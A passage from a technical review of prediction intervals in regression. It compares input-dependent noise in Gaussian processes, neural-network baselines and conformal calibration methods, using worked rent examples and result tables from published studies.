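k(x, x′) = s(x) s(x′) exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

where s(x) is the local signal standard deviation. This suits a function that is steep in one region and flat in another. A large s(x) widens the interval in the gaps between data points, and more data narrow it again, whereas a large noise variance keeps it wide however many data there are.

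A kernel's length scale can also vary with the input. Plagemann, Kersting and Burgard vary it in *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Regression using Point Estimates of Local Smoothness*, using point estimates instead of sampling. Tolvanen and colleagues expect varying the length scale to give similar predictions to varying the signal variance, because the data determine the ratio of signal variance to length scale better than either one alone.

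A third option is to split the input space into regions, which *A Residual Tree Gaussian Process Modeling Framework for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) does with a decision tree. Its test function had four regions with noise standard deviations of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. With 320 training points, the tree model had the best predictive scores of the three methods compared. One competitor could not adapt to the different noise levels and was overconfident in the noisiest region.

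### How the noise estimates go wrong

A noise level is harder to estimate than an average. With ten outcomes from one region and normal noise, the sample standard deviation will usually lie between 0.55 and 1.45 times the true value. With a hundred outcomes, the range narrows to between 0.86 and 1.14. If the second process is flexible enough to follow small groups of points, its noise curve will rise and fall by chance. One symptom is that the curve changes shape when the modeller refits it on a random half of the data.

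Potter and colleagues tested hetGP, an R package designed for repeated measurements, on simulated data with only one outcome per input. With 100 points, its 95% intervals covered about 75% of the outcomes, although it estimated the function more accurately than the other two methods. In preliminary tests with a second Gaussian process on large data sets, the noise estimates reacted too strongly to local fluctuations, so Potter and colleagues chose a less flexible smoother.

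The model can also treat signal as noise. Kersting and colleagues tested their method on radioactivity readings from Germany that included an outbreak at one location, which the method treated as noise. Its squared error was 58, compared with 25 for the standard Gaussian process, yet its predictive distribution was better because the estimated variance was high only at the outbreak. The high variance correctly flagged a hard input, but the prediction smoothed away the kind of event that a monitoring network is meant to detect. Unmodelled signal usually leaves residuals of the same sign at neighbouring inputs, whereas independent noise gives a mixture of signs. Patil and colleagues offer an optional safeguard that requires the noise level to change more slowly than the function.

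The iteration may also fail to converge. Kersting's procedure treats each round's noise estimates as observations, so a new round can make the fit worse, and the estimates can oscillate. Kersting and colleagues saw this only occasionally, when the estimates were already reasonably accurate. The remedy is to take smaller steps. Tolvanen and colleagues, who use a different algorithm that can also oscillate, suggest moving only 80% of the way to each new value. Potter and colleagues also take partial steps and cap extreme values, and their noise estimates usually converged in fewer than five rounds.

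Even when the estimates settle, the intervals can be too narrow, because a single best noise curve ignores uncertainty about that curve. Patil and colleagues compared the most likely noise levels with an average over many sampled ones, using a standard data set of accelerometer readings from a simulated motorcycle crash. Averaging gave a smoother noise curve and generally wider intervals. Far from the training data, the second process returns to its prior average. A flat much larger than any in the sample therefore gets a default noise level, and only the posterior variance marks it as unusual.

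### What repeated measurements add

Two outcomes at exactly the same input have the same value of f, so any difference between them is noise. Repeated measurements therefore separate noise from signal without any assumption about the shape of f. Each repeat must include a new draw of the noise, which rerunning a deterministic simulation cannot provide. Rent data contain only near-repeats, such as flats with the same floor area and number of rooms, so rent differences due to location or condition will count as noise.

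Repeats also reduce the computation. Patil and colleagues use an exact shortcut that requires only the number of outcomes at each distinct input, their average and their spread. With 50 distinct inputs and 50 repeats at each, it reduced their sampler's running time from two days to less than ten seconds. They also used it, with further approximations, on more than nine million simulated lake temperatures. These covered over 300,000 distinct inputs, each with about 31 repeats, one for each weather forecast in an ensemble.

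A few repeated observations at an input give only a weak estimate of the noise there. Stochastic kriging, an earlier method that estimates the variance separately at each input, requires at least ten repeats per input. A second Gaussian process, fitted to the noise variance, can work with fewer because it pools information from neighbouring inputs. If the total number of observations is fixed, more repeats mean fewer distinct inputs, so the noise estimate improves but the estimate of the function between inputs gets worse.

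### When varying noise is worth its cost

A modeller can start with the standard Gaussian process and plot its errors on held-out data. Each error should first be divided by the predicted standard deviation √(v(x) + σ²), so that a correct model gives a standard deviation of about 1 everywhere. Plotting these scaled errors against each input variable and against the prediction helps to separate the common cases:

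| Pattern in the plot | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An even band around zero | Roughly constant noise | Keep the standard model |
| A wider band in one region, with mixed signs | Noise that varies with the input | Add a noise process |
| A band that widens as the prediction rises | Noise that grows with the outcome | Try modelling the logarithm of the outcome first |
| Long runs of errors with the same sign | A function the model fits badly | Change the kernel or add an input variable |

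In the rent example, the scaled errors would have a standard deviation of 0.89 for ordinary flats and 1.33 for large ones. With only ten large flats, their standard deviation could easily fall anywhere between 0.73 and 1.93, so the plot could not reliably show a difference. With a hundred, the likely range is 1.14 to 1.52, and the difference would be clear.

The standard model is enough when the band is even, when the outcomes have almost no noise, or when only the predictions matter and they are already accurate. Varying noise is worth modeling when the plot shows a clear difference in spread, each region has many outcomes or repeated measurements, and someone will act on the width of individual intervals. If the difference is visible but there are few data, a straight line for the log noise level is safer than a flexible curve because it has only two numbers to estimate.

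## Building a fair neural-network baseline

A neural network for regression passes an input through layers of weights and returns one number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error on the training data. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, shows that this is equivalent to picking the weights that make the training data most probable, assuming outcomes are normally distributed around the prediction with the same fixed variance at every input. Because the network returns only the prediction, an interval has to come from a separate step.

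The quickest way to give the network intervals is to measure the standard deviation of its errors on flats it did not see in training, and extend every interval 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction. In the rent example, where errors have a standard deviation of €130 for ordinary flats and €300 for large ones, the overall standard deviation is √(0.9 × 130² + 0.1 × 300²) = €156, so every flat gets ±€305. The multiplier 1.96 relies on the errors being normally distributed. Split conformal prediction does not need that assumption, because it sets the width by counting how many of the errors on unseen flats fall within it.

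### Split conformal prediction

The procedure works with any model that returns a number:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. Compute the absolute error |y − ŷ(x)| for each of the n calibration examples, and sort these errors.
4. Calculate (1 − α)(n + 1) and round up to a whole number k. The k-th smallest error is q.
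5. Give every new input the interval from ŷ(x) − q to ŷ(x) + q.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 flats, with these errors in euros: 5, 15, 25, 40, 50, 65, 75, 90, 105, 120, 130, 150, 165, 190, 210, 240, 275, 330 and 520. For 90% coverage, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is €330. A predicted rent of €720 then has an interval from €390 to €1,050, and a predicted rent of €1,800 has one from €1,470 to €2,130.

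The calculation uses 20 instead of 19 because the new flat's error is ranked together with the 19 calibration errors. If the new flat is no different in kind from the calibration flats, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the 18th calibration error, so coverage is exactly 90%. A user who picked the 17th error, because 17 out of 19 is about 90%, would get an interval of ±€275 with only 85% coverage.

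This finite-sample correction matters less as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 errors and 90% coverage, it changes q from the 900th smallest error to the 901st. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19, q is the largest of them, €520. With 18 errors, k would still be 19, so no finite width guarantees that coverage.

The guarantee holds even if the errors are not normal and the network is inaccurate, but it requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. This condition fails if rents rise between calibration and use. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. With a single set of 19 errors, the true coverage will typically differ from 90% by six or seven percentage points in either direction, compared with about one point for a set of 1,000. For users who want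 more assurance about their own data set, Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, offer a second calibration method that limits the probability that coverage falls short by more than a chosen margin.

The width is constant because the score, the quantity that conformal prediction ranks, is the absolute error. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, point out that the absolute error is not scaled by anything that depends on the input, so the same q applies to every input. A different score, or a network with more outputs, gives intervals whose width varies with the input.

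### Five ways to vary the width

**A second output for the variance.** In 1994 Nix and Weigend introduced a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimises the average of

(y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x) + ½ log σ²(x)

which is the negative logarithm of the normal density, apart from a constant. The first term penalises errors that are large for the predicted variance, and the second penalises large variances. For an error of €300, the loss is 9.1 if the predicted standard deviation is €100, 6.2 if it is €300 and 6.9 if it is €900. The best choice matches the typical size of the error, and being too confident costs more than being too cautious.

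The variance output reflects noise and bias in the training errors, but the loss doesn't train it to be large for unfamiliar flats. A network that overfits will also underestimate the noise, because its training errors are too small.

In a deep ensemble, the variance among the networks' predictions measures model uncertainty. If each network also outputs a noise variance, the total variance is the sum of the model variance and the average noise variance. Suppose five networks predict €1,600, €1,700, €1,800, €1,900 and €2,000 for a large flat, each with a noise standard deviation of €240. The standard deviation of the five predictions is €141, so the total is √(141² + 240²) = €279, and the 95% interval extends €546 either way. Without the noise term, it would extend only €277. An ensemble of ordinary single-output networks therefore needs a separate noise estimate to produce prediction intervals.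 Even with noise included, the intervals don't account for errors that all the networks share.

**Dropout at prediction time.** Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which discourages overfitting. If the modeller keeps it on after training and runs the same input 50 or 100 times, the predictions differ, and their spread can replace that of an ensemble without the need to train several networks. This spread reflects model uncertainty but does not include noise in the data. It also depends on the share of units the modeller chose to switch off.

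**Quantile regression with a conformal correction.** A network can output the limits of the interval directly. To estimate the 95th percentile of rents for a given kind of flat, the training loss adds 0.95 for each euro by which the output is too low and 0.05 for each euro by which it is too high. Because a euro too low counts 19 times as much as a euro too high, training moves the output to a level that only about one rent in 20 exceeds. A second output for the 5th percentile completes a 90% interval. The two limits can be at different distances from the median, which suits skewed outcomes.

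Such limits often cover too few outcomes in new data. Romano and colleagues correct them with a calibration set. Each calibration outcome outside its interval is scored by its distance from the nearest limit, and each outcome inside by minus that distance. The method then moves both limits of every interval outwards by the k-th smallest score. If that score is €25, an interval from €1,300 to €2,300 becomes €1,275 to €2,325, and one from €520 to €920 becomes €495 to €945. Kivaranovic and colleagues instead use a network that outputs a lower limit, a median and an upper limit, and multiply the distances from the median by a common factor. In both methods, the differences in width come from the spread of the training outcomes, so they can be used to detect noise but not unfamiliar inputs.

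**Dividing conformal scores by a predicted error size** lets the interval width vary with the input. Let u(x) be any positive estimate of how large the error at x will be. The score becomes |y − ŷ(x)| / u(x), and the interval becomes ŷ(x) ± q × u(x). Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation u(x), which is €130 for ordinary flats and €300 for large ones. Then q is about 1.64 at 90%, and the intervals are ±€214 and ±€493. Doubling every u(x) halves q, so only the relative sizes matter. Adding a positive constant to u(x) makes the widths more similar, and a very large constant gives nearly constant-width intervals.

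The coverage guarantee holds for any such uncertainty estimate u, even a useless one, so correct coverage is no evidence that the wide intervals fall on the hard inputs. The estimate can come from a variance output, an ensemble, dropout or a second model trained to predict the first one's errors, and the intervals flag hard inputs only as well as that estimate does.

| Method | What the width responds to | What it can miss |
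|---|---|---|
| Variance output | Noise, and bias visible in the training errors | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Ensemble of single-output networks | Model uncertainty | Noise, and errors shared by all members |
| Ensemble with variance outputs | Noise and model uncertainty | Errors shared by all members far from the data |
| Dropout | Model uncertainty, roughly | Noise |
| Corrected quantile regression | Noise, including skewed noise | Unfamiliar inputs |
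| Scaled conformal score | Whatever the error estimate responds to | Whatever the error estimate misses |

### Constant against varying widths around a network

Kivaranovic and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds of conformal interval for networks. In their simulation, the outcome depended on the sum of five inputs between 0 and 1, and another 95 inputs were irrelevant. The noise variance was 1 plus the square of that sum, so the noise standard deviation could range from 1 to 5.1. They trained on 75,000 examples, calibrated on 25,000 and tested on 20,000, aiming for 90% coverage, and repeated the experiment ten times. Every method used one hidden layer of 200 units.

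The adaptive intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes across most of the range, although they were too wide at small sums, where data were scarce. The constant-width intervals covered too much where noise was low and too little where it was high. Under this design, if predictions were perfect, a constant width that covers 90% of outcomes overall would cover about 99% at a sum of 1.5 and about 79% at a sum of 3.5.

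They also used four real data sets, on bicycle rentals, motorway traffic, house prices and ages estimated from hand X-rays, with 20 random splits of each. The adaptive conformal intervals covered almost exactly 90% and were always among the shortest. With the extra outputs, the network predicted about as accurately as the constant-width network. But the constant-width intervals were also surprisingly short on average, so average width is a poor test of whether varying the width helps.

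A recent test holds the network fixed and changes only the score. Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, worked with a model of fusion experiments in which X-rays compress a fuel capsule. The model looks at an image of the capsule and infers how uneven the compression was. Because it is a generative model, it gives a slightly different answer on each run, and the standard deviation of 30 runs supplied u(x). They used 1,315 examples for calibration and as many for testing, with a target of 90%:

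| Unevenness predicted | Constant width | Coverage | Varying width (lower quartile, median, upper quartile) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between poles and equator | 0.152 | 89.8% | 0.119, 0.144, 0.174 | 90.5% |
| Towards one side | 0.121 | 89.8% | 0.079, 0.112, 0.141 | 89.0% |

Coverage was practically equal, and the median width fell by only 5% and 7% for the two quantities. The distribution of widths changed more. For the second quantity, a quarter of the intervals were at least a third narrower than the constant-width interval, and another quarter were at least 17% wider.

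The best adaptive method depends on what causes the errors. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* with two artificial time series and a 90% coverage target. On one, a sine wave with noise that was strongest near the peaks, quantile regression scored about 0.60 after conformal correction, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for constant widths. The score adds interval width to a penalty for misses, so lower is better. Dropout's widths also varied, but with the network's sensitivity rather than the noise. The paper describes this test inconsistently. In one place the noise belongs to the whole series, and in another it enters only at test time, in which case no network could have learned where it was.

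In the other series, the test portion contained two new oscillations and no noise. Dropout's spread grew there, and its scaled intervals regained their coverage. Quantile regression did not reach valid coverage with any score. Schweizer and colleagues chose this series as an extreme case, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its usual size.

The choice also mattered on real series. For solar power, which is never negative and often near zero, the same measure was 0.36 with constant widths and 0.22 or 0.23 with corrected quantile regression. On a weekly series from a forecasting competition, intervals scaled by the spread of dropout predictions covered too few of the true values.

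### How a weak baseline can mislead

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of interval on aircraft engine data, using 122 engines for training and validation and six for testing. The target coverage was 95%. One method trained a network to output both limits, directly penalising width and misses.

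| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width from held-out errors | 94% | 32.2 °C | 6.7 °C |
| Variance output | 96% | 37.1 °C | 6.5 °C |
| Directly trained limits | 98% | 39.7 °C | 7.6 °C |
| Dropout | 96% | 70.6 °C | 9.1 °C |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 35% | 6.8 °C | 6.1 °C |

The ensemble made the best predictions but had by far the worst intervals. Barry-Straume and colleagues describe the method as adding the variance of held-out errors to the disagreement between networks. The constant-width interval uses only that error variance, yet it is almost five times as wide as the ensemble's intervals, so the ensemble's intervals almost certainly left the error variance out. The 35% figure is therefore better evidence of what happens when the noise is omitted than of how well ensembles work.

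They judged the variance output to have the best balance of coverage and width, using a score that multiplies the width by a penalty when coverage is below target. Any shortfall at least doubles the score. The constant-width intervals missed the target by one percentage point, which raised their score from 32.2 to 86.9. If the errors are roughly normal, making these intervals 9% wider would raise their coverage from 94% to 96%, and at 35.2 °C they would still be narrower than those of the variance output. Small differences in the table deserve little weight anyway, because the results by flight phase do not match the overall results. The constant-width intervals covered 99% to 100% of outcomes in take-off, climb and cruise, but 94% overall.

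Poor tuning can make an adaptive network's intervals too wide to be useful. Pourkamali-Anaraki deliberately kept tuning to a minimum when predicting the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, whose strengths spanned about 80 units. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units that output a variance gave intervals with median widths of 171, 147 and 130, all wider than the range of the data. Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which allows for more extreme outcomes, reduced the median widths to 35, 22 and 19. No method consistently reached the 90% coverage target, and dropout's median coverage was between 40% and 60%.

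Dewolf and colleagues had similar trouble on two highly skewed data sets, where deep ensembles and dropout with a variance output gave intervals about a hundred times as wide as on other data. They left these results out. A Gaussian process would easily beat such networks, but that would not show that Gaussian processes give better interval widths than a sensible neural method.

### Hybrids of networks and Gaussian processes

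The choice between the two models is not all or nothing. A modeller can keep a trained network and fit a Gaussian process to its residuals, the differences y − ŷ(x). The kernel can compare both the inputs and the network's predictions:

k₁(x, x′) + k₂(ŷ(x), ŷ(x′))

The final prediction is the network's output plus the Gaussian process's estimate of the residual, and the Gaussian process also supplies the variance. If the network predicts rents about €150 too low for all large flats, the residuals for those flats have the same sign, and the Gaussian process can correct the predictions.

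As in any standard Gaussian process, the interval width depends on distance from the data, which here includes differences in predicted rent, and not on the size of nearby residuals. If a network has nearly memorised its training outcomes, its training residuals are tiny, and a Gaussian process fitted to them will underestimate the noise. Using residuals from held-out examples avoids this.

Another hybrid replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process. The remaining layers turn an input x into a list of features g(x), and the kernel compares g(x) with g(x′). This suits images, for which distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity. But training does not reward the network for preserving differences that don't help it predict the training outcomes. If every training flat had a kitchen, the features may ignore kitchens, so a flat without one can have features close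 to those of ordinary flats and get a narrow interval.

Lei-Cramer and colleagues use a Gaussian process in a more limited role. They reduce each X-ray image to six numbers and fit a Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each. The length scales show how much each number matters for predicting the target quantity, and they define which training images count as neighbours. The error estimate u(x) is the standard deviation of the true outcomes among the 30 nearest neighbours. This needs no ensemble, so it works with a network that always returns the same answer for a given image.

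With 30 runs averaged for the prediction, the hybrid's median widths were 0.152 and 0.113, compared with 0.144 and 0.112 for the standard deviation of the runs, at slightly lower coverage of 88% to 89%. With three runs, the hybrid's widths rose to 0.179 and 0.143, both wider than the constant-width intervals, whose predictions used more runs. A drawback of the hybrid's definition is that the interval can be wide at inputs the network predicts well, because neighbouring outcomes also differ where the true function is steep.

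### A checklist for a fair test

1. **Use the same data and inputs.** Both models need the same examples, input variables and test set, because a variable missing from one model shows up there as noise. Related records belong on the same side of the split, as in the engine study, where no engine appeared in both training and test data.

2. **Count the calibration data.** Dewolf and colleagues set aside half of the training data whenever a method needed calibration. A network trained on half the data should not face a Gaussian process trained on all of it, unless the aim is to compare complete procedures with the same total amount of data.

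3. **Give equal effort to tuning.** Identical settings are not enough, because methods differ in how sensitive they are. Kivaranovic and colleagues found the variance output very sensitive to its settings. Barry-Straume and colleagues instead searched the same ranges of settings for each method, 162 combinations in all, and let each keep its own best. For a Gaussian process, the search should include the kernel.

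4. **Equalise coverage before comparing widths.** The same calibration set can rescale every method's intervals, including those of the Gaussian process. Some allowance for chance is reasonable. The rule of Schweizer and colleagues accepts coverage down to 86.6% for a 90% target with 216 test cases, and compares widths and misses only among the methods that pass.

5. **Repeat the whole test.** Networks give different results from different random starts, and small test sets add more variation. Dewolf and colleagues used 50 random splits for each data set.

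6. **Include an adaptive neural method.** A deep ensemble with variance outputs is a strong candidate because it responds to both noise and model uncertainty, and corrected quantile regression is a cheaper one for noisy data. A full design has four sets of intervals, with constant and varying widths around each model. Comparing the two sets around the same model isolates the effect of varying the width, and comparing the two varying sets tests the Gaussian process against the network.

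## Checking and correcting the coverage of the intervals

The 95% coverage of a Gaussian process interval follows from the model's assumptions. If the true function is a random draw from the prior, and the noise is normal with the variance the model assumes, each interval has a 95% chance of containing its outcome, whatever the input. This is the strongest form of coverage, and it requires no calibration set, but it holds only if the kernel, the noise model and the fitted settings are all correct.

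Real data rarely meet these conditions. In atomistic simulation, *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) treats some model error as nearly certain, because practical models cut off interactions and describe the atoms only approximately. Fitting the settings to the data does not remove the problem. Maximum likelihood works well when the true kernel belongs to the chosen family but may fail otherwise (Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier, 2021, *Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method*).

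A wrong length scale, or a noise level assumed to be constant when it varies, can make the intervals too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others. If the noise has more outliers than a normal distribution predicts, the 95% intervals can be about right while the 99% intervals are far too narrow.

### How often the stated intervals miss

Papadopoulos first tested the ideal case, in which the true functions came from a Gaussian process and the model had the correct kernel and settings. He used ten artificial data sets, each with 500 training and 1,000 test examples. The model's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals missed 10.3%, 4.9% and 1.0% of outcomes, very close to the expected 10%, 5% and 1%.

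A second set of artificial data included outliers: one observation in ten had a noise standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. This time the model had to fit its own settings. Its 90%, 95% and 99% intervals missed 8.5%, 5.2% and 2.6% of observations. Even with perfect predictions, normal intervals based on the noise's overall standard deviation of 0.33 would miss 5.9%, 5.2% and 4.0%. Such intervals are too wide for the many ordinary observations and too narrow for the few extreme ones, and the two errors happen to cancel near the 95% level.

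The real data show a similar pattern. Papadopoulos used four standard data sets and ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each, fitting the settings by marginal likelihood from three random starting points. These are the shares of outcomes outside the intervals with the squared exponential kernel:

| Data set | Examples | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing (house prices by area) | 506 | 8.02% | 5.02% | 2.69% |
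| Auto-mpg (fuel consumption of cars) | 392 | 8.49% | 5.28% | 2.68% |
| CPU Performance (speed of processors) | 209 | 12.58% | 9.33% | 5.55% |
| Servo (response time of a mechanism) | 167 | 9.04% | 7.01% | 4.67% |

On the first two data sets, checking only the 95% intervals would have revealed no problem. On CPU Performance, about 12 of the 209 processors fell outside their 99% intervals, instead of the expected two.

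Changing the kernel hardly helped. Across the five kernels Papadopoulos tried, the miss rate of the 99% intervals stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% on the first two data sets, between 5.4% and 5.6% on CPU Performance, and between 3.8% and 5.0% on Servo. All five models assumed normal noise with constant variance, so that assumption is a more likely cause of the high miss rates than the kernel. Noise that varies with the input would produce the same pattern as outliers, because it also mixes many small errors with a few large ones.

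### A conformal correction that needs no calibration set

Split conformal prediction could repair the coverage, but it would take examples away from training. Papadopoulos instead uses the full version of conformal prediction, in which every example serves for both training and calibration. For a new input x, the method works like this:

1. Pick a candidate outcome for x, and add the pair to the training data.
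2. Predict each example in the enlarged set from all the others. This gives every example a leave-one-out error e and a predictive standard deviation s, which includes the noise.
3. Give each example the score |e| / s^(2/γ), where γ is a number the user chooses.
4. Keep the candidate if more than 5% of the scores, counting its own, are at least as large as its own.

The candidate outcomes that are not rejected form the 95% interval. A Gaussian process can test every possible outcome with little computation. If A is the inverse of K + σ²I for the enlarged set, the leave-one-out error of example i is the i-th entry of Ay divided by the i-th diagonal entry of A, and its variance is 1 divided by that diagonal entry. One matrix inversion therefore replaces all the refitting. Each error also changes linearly with the candidate outcome, so the ranking can change only at a limited number of values,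 and the algorithm checks only those.

The parameter γ controls how much the widths vary. With γ = 2, the score is the error divided by the standard deviation. In the rent example, an error of €300 scores 2.3 for an ordinary flat (standard deviation €130) and 1.0 for a large one (standard deviation €300). With γ = ∞, the divisor is always 1, and the widths are nearly constant. Values between 2 and ∞ reduce the variation, and γ = 1 exaggerates it by dividing by the variance.

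With γ = 2 and the squared exponential kernel, the corrected 99% intervals missed 0.7% to 1.1% of outcomes on the four real data sets, and the corrected 95% intervals missed 4.6% to 5.2%. The correction changed the shape of the error distribution as well as its scale. On Boston Housing, the average 90% interval became 10% narrower, while the average 99% interval became 37% wider.

Keeping all the data for training mattered on data sets this small. Papadopoulos also tried four methods that held back a quarter of the training data for recalibration. The 99% intervals from three of these methods missed well over 1% of outcomes. The fourth, a split conformal method, met its coverage targets, but its 99% intervals were infinitely wide on all four data sets.

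However, the guarantee does not always hold exactly, as *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) explains. Conformal prediction has to treat the new example exactly like the others. If the modeller fits the length scale and noise to the existing examples and then keeps them fixed, the new example has no influence on those settings, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. Papadopoulos fitted the settings this way, and the corrected 90% intervals missed slightly more than 10% of the true values on all four data sets, including 11.0% on CPU Performance.

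Pion and Vazquez measured the effect on a difficult test function with six inputs. When the settings came from separate data, average coverage matched the target. When they came from the same data, coverage was too low for small samples, but the difference had nearly vanished at 20 training points per input variable. Splitting the data restores the guarantee but increased the prediction error. With 60 points, using half for the settings and half for the predictions raised the typical error from 0.30 to 1.03.

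### Varying against nearly constant widths around the same model

The results for γ = 2 and γ = ∞ share the same data, kernel and fitted settings. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of letting the width follow the Gaussian process's own standard deviation. The table gives average widths for the squared exponential kernel, at practically equal coverage:

| Data set | 95%, varying | 95%, nearly constant | 99%, varying | 99%, nearly constant |
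|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, correct model | 1.442 | 1.853 | 1.905 | 2.953 |
| Artificial, with outliers | 2.259 | 2.532 | 3.866 | 4.092 |
| Boston Housing | 11.078 | 10.938 | 19.773 | 22.192 |
| Auto-mpg | 10.286 | 10.341 | 19.315 | 19.687 |
| CPU Performance | 165.0 | 176.9 | 253.4 | 537.3 |
| Servo | 2.872 | 2.798 | 6.699 | 7.372 |

When the model was correct, varying the width made the 95% intervals 22% narrower overall. Noise alone would have given intervals only 0.39 wide, so most of the width came from model uncertainty, which the Gaussian process measured correctly. On the real data, varying the width made the 95% intervals 7% narrower for CPU Performance and less than 1% narrower for Auto-mpg, but slightly wider for Boston Housing and Servo. On Servo, the intervals with nearly constant width were narrower at 95% with all five kernels.

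At 99%, the varying-width intervals were narrower than the constant-width ones on every data set, and less than half as wide on CPU Performance. With about 188 processors to train on, a 99% interval depends on the single largest score, so without scaling, the processor with the largest error sets the width for all of them. Scaling can shrink the intervals this much only if the largest errors fell on processors with large standard deviations. This suggests that the widths flag hard inputs, although the evidence comes from a handful of processors.

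### What average width leaves out

Input-dependent intervals can flag hard inputs even when their average width is close to that of constant intervals. In the rent example, they were only 4% narrower on average than the constant ones, but their widths separated the large flats perfectly from the ordinary ones.

In Papadopoulos's plots of the individual widths, the nearly constant intervals had the largest median width in almost all cases, even where their average was competitive. Varying the widths gave most inputs a narrower interval and a few inputs a much wider one, and those few pulled up the average. With γ = 1, the median was usually the smallest, but some intervals were so wide that the average often exceeded that of constant widths. The smallest average widths usually came from γ between 2 and 4. On Boston Housing, γ = 4 reduced the average 95% width to 10.589, 3% less than that of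 the nearly constant intervals. A user would have to choose γ without looking at the test data, so they might not get a reduction that large.

A lower average width also doesn't always mean better intervals. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times. In past records, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of the patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover at once, which is an interval of zero length. Both are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals are shorter on average, at 3.75 years against Alice's 4.

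The same trick works on real data. Min and colleagues gave a random few per cent of inputs an interval of zero width and widened the rest to compensate. With a target coverage of 90%, the average width fell on nine of ten data sets, by up to 5%. They had added a bias to the outcomes, which favours the trick, and they prove that it fails when the scores follow a normal distribution. Still, this meaningless manipulation reduced the average width by as much as most of the differences at 95% on Papadopoulos's real data.

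Min and colleagues propose exposing such randomness by running a method repeatedly on the same input and calibration data and measuring how much the width changes. A Gaussian process with fixed settings passes because its widths involve no chance. When conformal intervals were scaled by an error estimate retrained for each run, their widths did vary, though on most data sets much less than under the trick. Passing this test rules out only random widths, so a method that passes can still give the same wrong widths every time.

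### Other corrections, and where raw intervals are too wide

*Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) corrects the intervals with the jackknife+. This method fits one model per training example, leaving that example out, and scales the model's error on the omitted example by a power of the standard deviation. At a new input, each model gives a lower and an upper limit based on its own prediction and scaled error. A 95% interval runs from roughly the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits. With a 95% target, the jackknife+ guarantees only 90% coverage, which is weaker than the guarantee for full conformal prediction. A variant that starts from the lowest and highest of the models' predictions guarantees the full 95%, but its intervals are wider.

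Their main test used 1,000 runs of a simulator for deposits that clog the steam generators of nuclear reactors, 200 of them for testing. Two Matérn kernels gave these results for the 95% intervals:

| Intervals | Rougher kernel: coverage | Average width | Smoother kernel: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Gaussian process | 97.5% | 5.62 | 88.5% | 1.94 |
| Jackknife+, unscaled | 90.0% | 3.61 | 92.0% | 1.84 |
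| Jackknife+, scaled | 89.5% | 3.20 | 90.5% | 2.07 |
| Cautious variant, scaled | 92.0% | 3.52 | 96.0% | 2.48 |

The smoother kernel had less than a third of the squared error of the rougher one, but the coverage of its raw intervals was far too low, so accuracy is a poor guide to coverage. Scaling made the jackknife+ intervals narrower with the rougher kernel and wider with the smoother one, so again neither the scaled nor the unscaled intervals were clearly narrower on average.

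Jaber and colleagues also used the CPU Performance data, with only 42 test processors. The raw intervals covered 97.6% of them at all three levels, so one processor lay outside even its 99% interval. A test set of that size is too small to distinguish 99% coverage from 97%.

Raw intervals can also be too wide. Pion and Vazquez studied noise-free functions, for which the only uncertainty is about the function between the training points. They define coverage for one fixed function and one fixed training set, as the share of new inputs whose true value lies inside its interval. Users can check this share on a large test set, whereas the conformal guarantee averages over all the training sets that might have arisen. With 20 training points per input variable and 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals covered:

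| Test function | Raw Gaussian process | Papadopoulos's correction | Width relative to raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 88% | 93% | 1.59 |
| Ackley | 93% | 93% | 0.99 |
| Hartmann, three inputs | 95% | 94% | 0.99 |
| Dixon–Price | 92% | 93% | 1.06 |
| Rosenbrock | 91% | 93% | 1.08 |
| Branin | 100% | 96% | 0.60 |

Pion and Vazquez also propose a correction that does not use conformal ranking. It keeps the Gaussian process's predictions and relative widths, but replaces the normal distribution with one fitted to the leave-one-out errors, whose tails can be heavier or lighter. A moderately cautious version achieved 93% to 97% coverage on these functions. Its reported widths are hard to interpret because on Branin they average 1.9 times the raw widths, yet coverage fell from 100% to 97%. Widening every interval around the same centre cannot reduce coverage, so a few extreme runs probably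 dominate that average.

Acharki and colleagues change the kernel settings so that the leave-one-out intervals reach the target coverage. Among the settings that achieve this, they choose the ones whose predictions stay closest to the original model's. Unlike scaling every interval by the same factor, this can change the relative widths at different inputs.

### Correct overall and wrong for the hard inputs

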